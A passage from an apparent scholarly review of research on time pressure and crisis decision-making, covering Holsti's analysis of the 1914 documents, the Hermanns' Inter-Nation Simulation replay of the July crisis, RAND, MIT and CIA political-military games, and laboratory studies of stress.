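In the papers, leaders also tended to write that their own country had no choice and that the other side could still prevent the war. According to a message in the German files, Austria-Hungary could only press its demands by force, unless it was willing to give up being a great power. According to a French statement in the British files, France's alliance obliged it to fight. Meanwhile, the Kaiser thought Grey, the British foreign secretary, could have kept the peace just by telling France and Russia not to mobilise. Grey thought Germany could start mediation whenever it chose to "press the button". The Kaiser told the Tsar that the Tsar could still avert disaster.

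Some of this may have been for show, since every government wanted to blame somebody else. Holsti checked by looking separately at papers meant only for people inside each government, such as the Kaiser's marginal notes on telegrams, and found that they did not differ materially from the rest. He also considered whether the two monarchs were bargaining in the way the strategist Thomas Schelling had described, by leaving the last chance to avoid war to the other side. He concluded from their generals' actions that neither monarch was merely bluffing.

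The feeling of having no choice was partly accurate. The Russian generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria alone, and one of them, Dobrorolski, said that a mobilisation plan runs mechanically once somebody picks the moment. When the Kaiser tried at the last minute to send the army only against Russia, his chief of staff, Moltke, told him that "an army of a million cannot be improvised". This is close to Hermann's "reflexive" situation, in which officials carry out a plan they already have. But in 1914 the available plans were all for a bigger war than the civilians wanted at that moment.

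Small decisions also had large effects because the people making them had no time to think them through, or did not try to. On 25 July the Tsar approved the mobilisation of four military districts and the Black Sea fleet, and added "and Baltic" in his own hand. None of his ministers told him that a move in the Baltic was a hostile act towards Germany. The Russian fleet there was much weaker than the German navy, but the Kaiser calculated that Russian torpedo boats could close the straits out of the Baltic within sixteen hours. He ordered the German fleet home from Norway over the objections of his chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg.

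Holsti was less successful in studying the volume of messages. He wanted to know whether it overloaded the people who had to read them, but that requires a threshold for overload, and he says he discussed this problem without solving it.

### Why the ability to wait may not help

If leaders went to war because they felt rushed, an obvious remedy is to give them weapons they don't have to use immediately. American strategists in the 1960s called this the "capacity to delay response", and in 1964 John Raser and Wayman Crow built a version of the Inter-Nation Simulation around it. Holsti thought 1914 was a warning against relying on it. No country then could launch a fast strike that would destroy an enemy's ability to retaliate, so technically they could all safely wait. But in the final week, leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could launch such a strike and intended to.

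He concluded that a capacity to delay works only under two conditions. Leaders have to believe that they gain more by waiting than by acting now, and they have to believe that the enemy's leaders see it the same way. A small invented example shows why the second condition is so demanding. The numbers are what one country gets from each combination:

| | Enemy waits | Enemy mobilises |
|---|---|---|
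| **We wait** | 10 | −10 |
| **We mobilise** | 7 | 0 |

If both sides wait, each gets its best result. But being caught unready is very costly, so a government should wait only if it is confident enough that the enemy will. With *p* as the probability that the enemy waits, waiting is better when

*10p − 10(1 − p) > 7p*

which works out to *p* > 10/13, or about 77 percent. A government that puts the chance at 70 percent will mobilise even though it would much rather have peace, and even though its army could absorb the delay. Its enemy may be making the same calculation. Longer decision time helps here only if the two governments use it to convince each other that they intend to wait. In 1914 the Kaiser and the Tsar were exchanging telegrams until the end, and their messages mostly assigned responsibility.

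### The students' July crisis

The replay took place at Northwestern in the summer of 1961, two years before Hermann's experiment with the petty officers. Hermann and Hermann wanted to find out whether an Inter-Nation Simulation set up to resemble 1914 would reproduce features of the real crisis. They ran it twice, with students as the players. There were teams for Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain, but none for Serbia.

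The Hermanns disguised the countries to keep students from repeating the history they had learned about 1914. They gave the players a rewritten international history, statements of each nation's foreign and domestic policy, and edited versions of real diplomatic messages. They took the events from the Stanford group's chronology of the crisis, which was assembled from the documents, and set the simulation's basic numbers to suit each country.

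They also tried to reproduce the leaders, and first chose whom to represent, favouring people who had actually influenced the decisions and left enough writing to study. This sometimes meant passing over the person formally in charge. For France they included Philippe Berthelot, a foreign ministry official, because the president and the premier were away in Russia in July and the acting premier, a minister of justice, knew little about foreign affairs. For Austria-Hungary they chose Conrad and the foreign minister, Berchtold, over Emperor Franz Joseph, who was old and recovering from an illness.

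The Hermanns identified each leader's personality traits through content analysis of written material, using categories from standard personality questionnaires. They then matched students to leaders on these traits and gave the players personality sketches. This was probably the weakest step. The Hermanns call the results tentative because they could examine only a small sample of writing for each leader, and nobody checked whether a second coder would find the same traits. A student who scored like Conrad on a questionnaire also lacked his experience of watching the odds of a war get worse for eight years.

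To compare the runs with history, coders searched the students' messages for perceptions of hostility and of capability, meaning how strong each nation thought itself and others. Agreement between coders was .82 for hostility and .83 for capability, slightly below Holsti's figure but good enough for comparing groups. The two measures came from earlier Stanford work by Dina Zinnes, Robert North and Howard Koch, who had found that German leaders in 1914 knew they could not win a war on two fronts. Since those leaders went to war anyway, a strong feeling of threat can apparently outweigh a weak military position, and the Hermanns could look for the same pattern among the students.

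At least one of the statistical comparisons was fragile. The Hermanns used Zinnes's 1914 data for only the five countries in their simulation. When Zinnes ran a similar test that included Serbia, the result was no longer significant. Five countries give twenty pairs in which one country perceives another, and a sixth adds ten more, so adding one country can easily change the result. With almost no Serbian documents, it is hard to tell whether Serbia was really different or only badly recorded.

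The lack of geography was a bigger problem here than in the Great Lakes experiment. The Inter-Nation Simulation has no map, and the disguised messages did not mention where anything was. The Hermanns asked players to draw maps of their world to see whether they placed enemies closer than allies, but the results were too ambiguous to report. Leaving out geography does little harm when a note sets a fifteen-minute deadline, but in 1914 much of the time pressure was geographical. Moltke's plan was strong in the west and weak in the east, and the Kaiser's hurry to bring back his fleet depended on how many hours Russian boats were from the Danish straits. The students were given the leaders' quarrel without the distances and railways that were the main reason the leaders thought they couldn't wait.

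### Did the players know what they were playing?

Players who recognise the crisis as July 1914 know how it ended, which nobody did at the time, and this could spoil the replay in two opposite ways. Some may hold back where a real leader would not have, because they know that the next few moves may kill millions of people. Others may decide that there is supposed to be a war and play towards it. The first reaction would make the simulation look worse than it is, and the second would make it look better.

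In a questionnaire afterwards, the Hermanns asked players to rate how closely the simulation resembled each historical situation on a list. Many players marked 1914, but most marked several situations, and the Hermanns could not tell how much more the simulation had reminded people of 1914 than of, say, Hitler's ultimatum to Poland. The list probably prompted some answers, and they thought an open question would have produced fewer references to the First World War. They also did not ask when players noticed the resemblance, which matters because a player who noticed it only in the last few minutes would have played almost the whole crisis unaware of it.

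Some evidence also suggested that a messenger had mentioned the parallel to several players near the end of one run. Messengers carried the notes between teams and so saw more of the exchange than any player did, and six of the nine messengers reported a similarity to the First World War. This suggests that the disguise was fairly thin for anyone who could see all the notes, and that players were less likely to recognize the parallel partly because they saw only their own share.

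This difficulty is worse in newer replays. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) used agents built on large language models to simulate the countries in the world wars. A model trained on a large part of what people have written about 1914 needs much less of a hint than a student does to recognize the crisis.

### What two runs can show

With only two runs, whether the students went to war is one of the least informative facts about the replay. By the usual 5 percent standard, the chance of war in such a simulation could be as low as 22 percent even if both runs had ended in war, and as high as 78 percent if both had ended in peace. One of each would be compatible with almost any figure. Even a known figure would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how likely war was in the real July. If war was unlikely but happened anyway, an accurate simulation would usually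 end in peace.

Comparing patterns of perception, as the Hermanns did, makes more sense because each run contains many messages. But the same few students wrote those messages in reaction to one another, so the messages are not independent. This is the same grouping problem as with the 325 petty officers, and it is more severe here.

Hermann and Hermann wrote that their data were "sufficient only to illustrate what might be done in an expanded research program", and they presented the work mainly as a trial of a method for evaluating simulations. They had doubted whether to publish it, but by 1967 copies of the Navy report had run out, nobody had done a fuller set of historical runs, and others had been discussing the pilot for years, including the political scientist Sidney Verba, who devoted several pages of a 1964 critique in *World Politics* to the gap between simulation and reality.

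A basic disagreement in that debate is over how closely a simulation has to match the real crisis. A strict standard would require the students' crisis to reproduce particular events, such as a Russian mobilisation followed by a German ultimatum. A looser one would require only what Hermann called hypothesis validity, for instance that nations which feel more threatened become more hostile. The looser standard is easier to meet and more useful to someone who cares about the next crisis, but many different simulations could satisfy it, including some that produce the right pattern for the wrong reasons.

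### Zinnes's comparison

Zinnes applied the looser standard by comparing the 1914 documents with a different set of Inter-Nation Simulation runs, which Richard Brody had designed to study the spread of nuclear weapons without trying to imitate 1914. Relationships that appeared in both would be more likely to be general features of hostile alliances.

Brody's simulated world had seven nations in two alliances, which makes 42 directed pairs, 18 within an alliance and 24 across. The hypotheses concerned how these pairs differ. For example, nations should see more threat from the other alliance than from their own, and those that perceive more hostility should express more. Zinnes tested each hypothesis separately on the simulation and on 1914, and treated the two as comparable where both results were significant at the 5 percent level.

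The 1914 data supported almost every hypothesis about expressed hostility that the simulation had supported. But she had to use a different measure of hostility for each. For the simulation, Brody had used an index developed by the psychologist Timothy Leary, which combines several themes in a message into one score. Nobody had coded the 1914 papers for all of those themes, so she counted hostile statements instead.

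To see whether this mattered, Zinnes reanalyzed the simulation by counting statements in the same way as for 1914. Most of the support disappeared. The simple counts were slightly negatively correlated with the Leary index, although the index was built from the same themes. She called this a paradox that she could not explain. The simulation therefore agrees with history on the Leary index but generally not on the simple counts, the measure used for the historical data.

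There are also fewer separate confirmations than there seem to be. The psychologist Dean Pruitt pointed out to Zinnes that some of the hypotheses imply others. If nations in opposite alliances perceive more threat from each other and express more hostility toward each other, then perception and expression will be correlated across all pairs of nations, whether or not one causes the other. Zinnes did further tests to allow for this. She also warned that 1914 was a single case and perhaps an unusual one, because the crisis ended in war.

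The Inter-Nation Simulation also did poorly in a later, broader test. Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, compared relationships between nations' characteristics and their behavior, and found that the simulation matched the real world in just under half of them. His own version, in which computer rules replaced the players, matched about two-thirds. It resembled history more closely when he treated each simulated period as a decade rather than a year, and he concluded that it was better suited to long trends than to short-term changes. His version took its basic economic and political formulas from the Inter-Nation Simulation, so when players act out a crisis that lasts days, the outcome probably depends almost entirely on the players rather than on those formulas.

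Zinnes's results concern hostility and are not direct evidence about haste. Together with Hermann's finding that players were more likely to act when they thought the other side was hostile, they make it plausible that mutual suspicion works similarly inside and outside a simulation. There is no comparable match between simulations and real crises for the effect of a deadline.

### Haste or intent

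All this work assumes that stress or lack of time during the crisis affected what leaders chose. Many historians think leaders chose war deliberately. If so, governments spent the frantic last week carrying out a decision they had already made, and another fortnight would have changed little.

Holsti quotes Theodore Abel's 1941 article as an opposing view, because Abel held that governments decide on war long before the fighting starts. For Germany, one of the four scholars in Cambridge University Press' *Beginning the Great War* (2014) points to a "war council" of December 1912 that postponed a general conflict until preparations were complete. Herwig, in *Military Doomsday Machine*, extends the argument to every capital. He argues that small groups of men made the decisions deliberately, as moves in a competition they thought they understood, but were mistaken about the consequences.

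Zagare thinks the war was in a sense unintended, because Austria-Hungary and Germany both believed that Russia would stand aside, but that nothing about it was accidental. He models the crisis as a game between a Challenger (Austria-Hungary and Germany) and a Defender (Russia and France). The Challenger can accept the status quo or make a demand. If it makes a demand, the Defender can concede, respond in kind or escalate. Zagare treats Russia's partial mobilisation as a response in kind. After such a response, the Challenger can settle for a limited conflict or escalate. If it escalates, the Defender must choose between backing down and all-out war.

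The crucial choice is whether to escalate after the response in kind. Let *W* be what the Challenger gets if it escalates and the Defender backs down, *L* what it gets from a limited conflict, *A* what it gets from all-out war, and *p* its estimate of the chance that the Defender backs down. Escalating is worthwhile when

*pW + (1 − p)A > L*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *(L − A) ÷ (W − A)*. With invented values of 80 for *W*, 50 for *L* and 0 for *A*, the threshold is 62.5 percent. A Challenger that puts the chance at 80 percent will escalate, calmly and rationally, into a war it does not want, if the Defender in fact means to fight. The number of hours available appears nowhere in this calculation.

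Time pressure could still matter through *p*, because a wrong estimate does most harm when there is no time to correct it. The evidence for this is mixed. Zagare says that after Russia's partial mobilisation on 29 July, German leaders thought Russian intervention much more likely than the Austrians did. Bethmann-Hollweg hinted that day that Vienna should talk directly to St Petersburg, and on 30 July he urged it to accept mediation. Berlin had learned quickly but could not stop what it had encouraged, and more days might have helped. But Vienna received these warnings and carried on. It could also have accepted British mediation, or the Kaiser's suggestion to occupy Belgrade temporarily and stop there. The Austrians knew of these alternatives and did not want them, so it is hard to blame their decision on a narrowed search for options.

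Vienna's refusals do not show what it wanted, because it would have avoided mediation whether it preferred a continental war or expected Russia to stay out. Historians also still disagree about the larger question of the war's origins. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes a century of debate in which no consensus has lasted long. The German historian Fritz Fischer's argument that Germany sought the war in order to expand dominated the debate in the 1960s, but according to Zagare most scholars now find it incomplete at best, because it looks almost entirely at Germany.

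Holsti's counts of references to time cannot show whether leaders were rushed into war or had already decided on it. Leaders would write more about time in the last week in either case, since those who had already decided would be trying to get their armies moving first. Separating the two explanations requires evidence from people who tried to change course and found that they had no time. Three such people, all outside Vienna, were the Kaiser, who tried to turn his army east; Bethmann-Hollweg, who sent late telegrams; and the Tsar, who cancelled mobilisation but gave in again a day later.

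The most reasonable reading is that leaders deliberately chose to attack Serbia and risk a larger war, and that a shortage of time helps explain why those who had second thoughts could not act on them. Haste contributed more to the war's spread than to its start.

Some of the haste was also intentional. Once the Tsar had agreed to general mobilisation, his foreign minister, Sazonov, told the chief of staff to give his orders, smash his telephone and disappear for the rest of the day, so that the Tsar could not change his mind. Conrad had Austria-Hungary's mobilisation ordered a day ahead of schedule, which guarded against the Emperor changing his mind. While Bethmann-Hollweg was urging restraint on Vienna, Moltke was wiring it to mobilise at once. In London, Churchill called up the naval reserves after the Cabinet had declined to approve it. These men shortened the time available to their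 own colleagues, whereas in Hermann's experiment the organisers set the deadline for every player. A simulation can reproduce what they did only if players on the same team have different aims and can act independently.

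## RAND, MIT and CIA crisis games

The players at Great Lakes and Northwestern were petty officers and students. In free-form games, analysts and officials played the governments of real countries. Because these people were busy, organisers usually packed days of imaginary crisis into a few sessions, so the players worked to two deadlines. A scenario might give the American president until Thursday to answer a Soviet move, while the people playing his advisers had to hand in their answer before lunch. A real crisis has only the first kind of deadline. When players in a game make a poor decision, it is often hard to tell whether the scenario's deadline or the game's schedule was responsible.

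### Three European crises at RAND

The three games that Averch and Lavin described in 1964 simulated crises in Europe set between 1966 and 1969. A Blue team played the United States and a Red team the Soviet Union, and either could escalate to nuclear war.

Seventeen people took part in the first game, the North Flank Exercise. The organisers confined play to two successive afternoons so that experts who could spare no more time could take part. Teams of five read about the crisis, then went to separate rooms, where they had about an hour to agree on contingency plans and the reasons for them. Everybody then met in one room, where the teams revealed their plans to each other and the control team decided what would have happened. The teams then withdrew to plan again.

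The teams could not combine their members' views into a single plan. Averch and Lavin blamed the short caucuses and the lack of authority within the teams. Each team's captain was mainly its spokesman and was reluctant to force a decision on members who had not had time to talk through their positions. An hour divided among five people is only twelve minutes each, for both argument and drafting. The joint meetings made things worse, because each side then made its next secret plan knowing what the other intended.

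Averch and Lavin describe two redesigns that followed:

| | North Flank | Central Front | South Flank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of play | Two afternoons | Five mornings in one week | Two weeks |
| Meetings | Separate caucuses, then everyone together | Both teams at once, in separate rooms | Teams on alternate mornings |
| Authority in the Blue team | Captain as spokesman | Captain responsible for getting one decision, usually by vote | President and Secretary of State, with a military section under them |
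| A main complaint afterwards | No unified plan | Too little chance for research or outside advice | Slow, filtered communication between the two sections |

The Blue team in the Central Front game never reached a consensus on how to escalate, even though it had a week and a captain whose job was to get a decision. Some of the trouble in the North Flank game was therefore probably real disagreement among strategists, which another hour would not have resolved. Averch and Lavin still thought time pressure did some harm in the second game. It helped fix the players' attention on the immediate confrontation, and they had little incentive to try moves in unfamiliar fields.

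They were very satisfied with the South Flank procedures. If two weeks meant ten working days, each team had about five sessions, no more than in the Central Front game, but it now had a free day between sessions to look things up and consult people. The Blue team also had a clear hierarchy for the first time, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

The hierarchy also allowed soldiers and civilians on the same side to want different things, as they had in July 1914. But the military section could only propose moves, and the political section chose which to include. Unlike Churchill, no player could act on his own authority.

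### Why the games escalated quickly

Averch and Lavin were unsure whether a real crisis in Europe would stop at a lower level of violence than their games reached, since both superpowers had vital interests there. They were more confident that it would escalate more slowly. The pace of escalation depends on how many options, especially diplomatic ones, a government has at each level of violence, and the games offered few.

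All messages went through the control team, which could refuse to pass them on. Ambassadors could not meet privately, and no team could send an envoy it could later disown. A team that wanted to know what its opponent meant therefore had to send a formal note or move forces. Notes without military moves and attempts to calm things down both tended to look weak. Waiting often meant losing a good option, whereas real governments can keep talking while they wait.

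The Blue teams argued at length about whether to escalate in small steps or large jumps. Small steps test the opponent's intentions at little risk and leave him room to back down, but he can predict and match them. The players decided to start with small steps and make large jumps if those failed. The Red teams matched Blue's early moves one for one, so Blue concluded that more small steps were useless and made a large jump without testing Red's intentions further. Averch and Lavin thought this approach often produced too little pressure at low levels of violence and too much at high ones.

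The teams had too little time to think and too few exchanges with the other side. Doubling the length of every session would have improved the discussion within each team, but each team would still have had only one or two notes from which to guess what the opponent wanted.

The control team also had its own reasons to keep a crisis going. In the South Flank game, a third country did not answer a note from Blue, and Red learned that that country's loyalty was wavering. When Red told the control team it was willing to yield to Blue's terms, the control team changed the third country's behaviour so that the exercise could continue. How far the game escalated therefore depended partly on how long its organisers wanted to play.

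An older pair of RAND games also shows how much outcomes can vary for reasons other than the deadline. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) compares games that two rival RAND divisions built in the 1950s. The mathematicians' version was highly abstract and went nuclear several times. In one game the superpowers used hydrogen bombs among their first moves, and a third player, an invented Middle East, then occupied both. The social scientists' version was much more realistic and never went nuclear. One of the social scientists, W. P. Davison, recalled that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility" and became extremely cautious, including some who had called for bold policies in their own writing. The article attributes the contrast to realism, which engaged the players' emotions. The two divisions may also have attracted different kinds of people, so the comparison does not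 prove that realism made the difference.

### Surprise in a game people have agreed to play

Averch and Lavin admitted that "no amount of imagination in game design and play" can make up for the role of surprise in real life. Players in a free-form game arrive knowing that there will be a crisis, and the scenario describes it before their first move. Hermann's petty officers, by contrast, governed their countries for six periods before the crisis came. Free-form players can still surprise one another. The RAND teams timed their notes to maximize surprise and forestall countermoves, but Averch and Lavin found such moves hard to evaluate.

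The usual advice on running these games makes surprise even less likely. Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, drew on about thirty years of experience, including designing the procedures for all three European games. He wanted each new situation to seem plausible to the players, and noted that a situation seems more plausible to them if it resembles something they have already discussed. He also advised against freak accidents with large consequences, and would allow unexpected trouble from third parties only where it served the game's purpose.

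These are sensible rules for keeping experts interested, but they exclude events nobody expected. President Kennedy said after the Cuban missile crisis that he did not think his government had expected Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba, because it "would have seemed such an imprudent action". A control team that followed Jones's advice might well have rejected that move as implausible.

### The stopped clock

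In the games Jones describes, game time normally stops while the teams deliberate. A game has three or four moves, and teams typically have three or four hours for each. Between moves, game time may jump ahead by minutes, hours or days.

Suppose it is noon on Monday in the scenario and an ultimatum expires at noon on Tuesday. The team talks for three hours, but it is still noon on Monday in the scenario when they finish. The control team may then move the game to Monday evening. The ultimatum limits which moves can take effect in time, but the team can discuss them for as long as the organisers' timetable allows.

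In most cases, Jones advised against letting the game clock run during the discussion, which would give players six real hours to meet a six-hour deadline. A real president can put large staffs to work in that time, while the players have to do everything themselves. A running clock would at best feel contrived and at worst produce careless or frivolous decisions. In Brecher's terms, the players would have the right amount of clock time but too much to do in it. However, large organisations are slow to give advice, and Jones conceded that a small group cannot accurately reproduce this delay. A game may therefore exaggerate time pressure in one respect and understate it in another.

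The short timetable affects the usual measures of decision quality, such as how much information a team gathers. Jones wrote that teams almost always prepare their moves in haste. A vital order may get one sentence and an afterthought several paragraphs, so he suggested putting a silent observer in each room to learn what the team meant. He also told players who discovered an unforeseen problem to estimate its likely solution and leave detailed study until after the game. A team that gathered little information may therefore only have been following instructions.

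Cutting a game to a single move saves more time but introduces an end-of-game effect. Jones warned that a team may choose differently if it knows it will not have to live with the results. His remedy was to spell out the future risks and penalties of each option. This probably helps, but it doesn't fully replace having to deal with those penalties later in the game.

Organisers still find it difficult to get exceptional players for a full day, and getting them for three days is "virtually impossible", according to Inkstick's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*.

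### What the MIT players thought

Lincoln Bloomfield and his colleagues at MIT ran nine political-military games from 1958 to 1964, with 148 senior players from government, the armed forces, universities and private organisations. *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965) reports the views of the 82 players who answered questions about the games. The Navy's Project Michelson, to which Hermann reported his experiment, sponsored the last games.

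Nearly two thirds of the players described their involvement as extreme or intense. According to Barringer and Whaley, the pressure began when players had to make decisions within fixed time limits, and it grew as they competed within and between teams. Very few players thought the lack of real penalties spoiled the atmosphere of crisis. A tight game timetable can apparently make experienced people feel they are in a crisis, whatever the deadline in the scenario.

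Respondents were less impressed by the way organisers handled events. The most common complaint was about the control team's guidance of the game, including its treatment of time, which 38 of 74 named when asked what was unrealistic. Only 8 of 62 named it when asked what was realistic. The category covers much more than time, so considerably fewer than 38 may have objected to the treatment of time itself.

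Of 77 players, 25 said they had been more willing to take risks than they would have expected, 9 said less willing, and 43 said neither. The answers about aggressiveness were similar. This fits the fast escalation in the RAND games, but it is weak evidence about the effects of haste. Players were judging their own behaviour, in some cases years later, and Barringer and Whaley suggested instead that people may take more risks when nothing real is at stake.

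Of 73 players who answered, 56 thought that someone who had played a game would see more alternatives in a similar real crisis, and 42 of 48 thought the alternatives would be better. Critics feared that a game would instead fix one version of a crisis in an official's mind. To check, Barringer and Whaley asked fourteen multiple-choice questions about situations from the earlier games. People who had played the game a question was based on answered much like everyone else, and Barringer and Whaley concluded that gaming does not narrow the range of choice.

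The test cannot support that conclusion. The questionnaire supplied the alternatives, so respondents did not have to think of any. Often, fewer than ten of the answers to a question came from people who had played the relevant game. If similar answers were evidence that games do not narrow people's thinking, they would be equally good evidence against the players' belief that games broaden it.

### Mandel's test

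In *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises*, Mandel (1977) measured how teams made decisions during games instead of relying only on players' opinions. He used records of professional games at RAND and MIT, student games at Yale, and his experience of directing two CIA games as a summer intern, one about a dispute among the Kurds, Iraq and Iran and the other about China and Vietnam. The RAND scenarios ranged from tension between India and Pakistan to a Soviet invasion of China. Mandel used Hermann's definition of a crisis.

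Mandel had two sets of hypotheses. The first was that games change how a government makes decisions. He thought that crises distort decision-making mainly because of the setting in which officials work, so a game might reduce the distortion. The second concerned how countries see each other. He attributed these perceptions to deep-seated beliefs, which a game could reveal but not change.

To test for changes in decision-making, he counted features of it in each period of a game and applied an F-test, which uses the ratio

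*F = variation between periods ÷ variation within periods*

A large value means that the periods differ more than ordinary variation would explain. He tested perceptions by comparing the ratings of teams that acted with those of teams that observed, using the Mann-Whitney test, which Holsti had applied to the 1914 papers.

Mandel concluded that gaming improves decision-making during crises, and a number of the analysts who played in the CIA games had remarked on the improvement without his asking. But a change from one period to the next does not show that the game caused it, because any group may work better after several hours on the same problem. A fair comparison needs groups that study the problem for just as long without playing. If decisions improve while the sessions stay equally short, some of the apparent effect of time pressure in a first session may come from unfamiliarity with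 the problem or with teammates.

Better decisions in a game also do not necessarily lead to better decisions by a government. Mandel mentions a series of Pentagon games in 1964 in which senior officials, including the Air Force general Curtis LeMay and the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, played out the bombing of North Vietnam. The surprising result was that the bombing would not have much effect. The United States still began a sustained bombing campaign the following year.

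The Yale games repeated a July 1975 CIA game about islands that both China and Vietnam claimed, after one of the CIA players had given a talk on the crisis. The students' results were similar to the experts' and to those from RAND and MIT. Mandel inferred that researchers may not always need professional players to draw valid conclusions. Jones held almost the opposite view, that a game without knowledgeable players is at best a training exercise and at worst useless.

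Jones wanted games to produce new ideas about a real problem, and students are unlikely to have such ideas. Mandel wanted to find general patterns in how groups decide. Mandel's result is more relevant to a study of deadlines, but it rests mainly on one scenario, and a small sample can make groups look alike even when they differ.

### Telling the two deadlines apart

None of these games changed the scenario's deadline while keeping everything else the same. At RAND, Kahan, Jones and Darilek built a game around a model of how the superpowers behave in crises (*A Design for War Prevention Games*, 1985). Niblack and Kanter later ran an experimental game meant to test hypotheses rather than train officials (*Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, 1990). They recorded the play for later analysis and designed the game so that they could change a key variable and run it again. Their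 hypotheses were tentative and their conclusions were about gaming as a research method, so the study does not show what a shorter deadline does, but this kind of design could be used to test it.

Such an experiment would have to vary the scenario's deadline and the length of the players' sessions separately. The numbers below are invented and give the average number of alternatives that a team discusses:

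| | One-hour session | Four-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| **Six-hour deadline in the scenario** | 3 | 5 |
| **Six-day deadline in the scenario** | 4 | 6 |

Here the longer session adds two alternatives and the longer deadline adds one. A researcher who compared only a short session about an urgent crisis with a long session about a slow one might attribute the whole difference of three alternatives to the deadline in the scenario. The number of alternatives is also a better measure than speed, because a team with a one-hour session has to answer sooner than a team with a four-hour session. When ARPA commissioned its 1977 study of crisis simulation, it asked for measures other than response time. The study recommended planning simulations in sets so that researchers could compare the results.

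Jones pointed out that when a game is repeated, the same players will have learned from the earlier one, while different players bring different ideas that make a mechanical comparison impossible. Players also can't be surprised by the same crisis twice. The best solution is to use new players each time, assign them to the four versions at random and run enough games for their differences to average out. Ten runs of each version, with two teams of five in each game, would require 400 players. MIT found 148 in about seven years, so an experiment of this size would almost certainly have to rely on students.

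## Time pressure and decision quality in laboratories and real crises

Psychologists can shorten a deadline while keeping everything else the same, which the organisers of crisis games hardly ever managed. But many of the psychologists' subjects are students doing small tasks, so the results need checking against evidence from real crises, and the two agree less well than one might hope.

### A hundred studies of people under stress

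In their 1975 review, Shapiro and Gilbert sorted the research into 81 propositions and asked which were solid enough to guide policy. They judged about fifteen areas well supported, seven about individuals and eight about groups. The harm done by time pressure was among the most important. As time pressure increases, people consider fewer alternatives and become more likely to decide before they need to and to choose wrongly.

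The test for "well supported" was lenient. A relationship needed only two methodologically sound studies behind it, provided that researchers had examined it in real decisions or that it seemed "intuitively applicable" to such decisions.

Usdansky and Chapman nevertheless found that people hurried through a word-choice task made more of a kind of error that normally distinguishes schizophrenic patients from other people. Mackworth and Mackworth gave people five times as many decisions to make in the same amount of time, and the number of errors rose fifteenfold, so the error rate tripled. This supports Brecher's point that pressure depends on the amount of work as well as the time available.

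These tasks had correct answers. Shapiro and Gilbert call them problem-solving because the subject knows all the alternatives and what each will lead to, whereas an official in a crisis has to think of the alternatives and guess at the consequences. They illustrate the difference with an experiment in which Lieblich gave students electric shocks while they chose between bets on playing cards. The students chose riskier bets under stress, but they knew the odds and payoff of every bet. Shapiro and Gilbert were less concerned about the shocks than about the bets, since stress may affect people in much the same way whatever causes it.

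People under stress also tend to overestimate how much time has passed. Two experiments and a field study of emergency medical services found this, which makes it one of the better-supported propositions in the review. A short deadline causes stress, the stress makes the deadline seem closer, and that causes more stress. An official could therefore answer an ultimatum hours before he has to.

The review is only partly an independent check on the simulations. Charles Hermann's simulation work is the source of its claim that people in a crisis stop distinguishing properly between alternatives, and Margaret Hermann's is the source of its claim that intense threats and short deadlines arouse fear and hostility. Treating these claims as further support for the Great Lakes results would count the same evidence twice. The experiments on word choices and error rates are independent evidence.

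Shapiro and Gilbert also found disadvantages to a long crisis. People took more risks the longer they worked at a task, whether they received good or bad news. In a simulated war, players thought their position less risky by the fifth trial than in the first, although the researchers had held the actual risk constant. Goals can also change. In an experiment by Deutsch and Krauss, players who kept losing carried on as before, but now to make the other player lose too.

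The review still recommended doing everything possible to gain time, above all by recognising a crisis early. That seems right, because officials who gain days before a confrontation starts can think without the fatigue and frustration that build up during a long one.

### Moderate stress and severe stress

Most of the studies of stress and decision-making that Shapiro and Gilbert reviewed found that moderate stress improves decisions and severe stress damages them. People under no pressure have little reason to make an effort. Some pressure makes them concentrate, and too much overwhelms them. George (1986) draws this relationship as an inverted U in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, with performance rising as stress increases to a threshold and then falling.

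An invented formula shows why the claim is hard to test. Let *s* be stress on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose that

*quality = 50 + 10s − s²*

Quality then peaks at *s* = 5. An experimenter who compares stress levels of 2 and 5 sees quality rise from 66 to 75. One who compares 5 and 8 sees it fall from 75 to 66. One who compares 3 and 7 gets 71 both times and concludes that stress makes no difference. All three are studying the same curve, but their results look contradictory unless they can measure stress on a common scale.

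Researchers had no such scale. Shapiro and Gilbert wrote that nobody had been able to measure the threshold between helpful and harmful stress. George added that it varies with the person, the task, the occasion and the group. He mentioned flustered or faster speech as possible signs that somebody has passed it, but thought it would be very difficult to establish signs that hold for people in general. Without an independent measure of stress, the inverted U can fit almost any result, because one can always say afterwards that stress was moderate where people did well and severe where they did badly. One study in the review, by Ray, found that even mild stress made decisions worse. Shapiro and Gilbert attributed part of the disagreement to the lack of a shared idea of what "mild" meant.

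The review also treats time pressure as one component of stress, yet it claims that more time pressure always leads to worse choices. If moderate stress helps, a moderately tight deadline should sometimes help too, and there is some evidence that it does. In 1999, Kelly and Karau unexpectedly found that hurried groups solved a "hidden profile" better than groups with plenty of time. Bowman (2002) took up this result in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*.

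A hidden profile is a problem that a group can solve only by pooling what its members know. Suppose drug A has three advantages, and all three members of a group have read about them. Drug B has six, but each member has read about a different two. Everyone arrives preferring A, by three advantages to two, although together they know enough to see that B is better. This resembles a crisis meeting in which the diplomat, the general and the intelligence officer each know something the others don't. If hurried groups can do better at this kind of task, a deadline does not automatically prevent people from sharing information.

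### How stress affects officials

George was a Stanford political scientist who had long studied how presidents decide. He warned that most laboratory work used students, often working alone on simple tasks, whereas leaders are older and more experienced and have staffs. With that caution, he listed what acute stress does to a complicated decision.

Attention narrows, so officials can miss an important part of the situation or forget one of the interests at stake. They consider fewer alternatives, and not necessarily the best ones. They fall back on what worked before, whether or not the new case resembles the old one. They think less about side effects and the longer term. They also come to believe that they have few options themselves, while the opponent could still prevent disaster. That last effect closely matches Holsti's findings on 1914, but George relied on Holsti's work, so the match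 is not independent confirmation.

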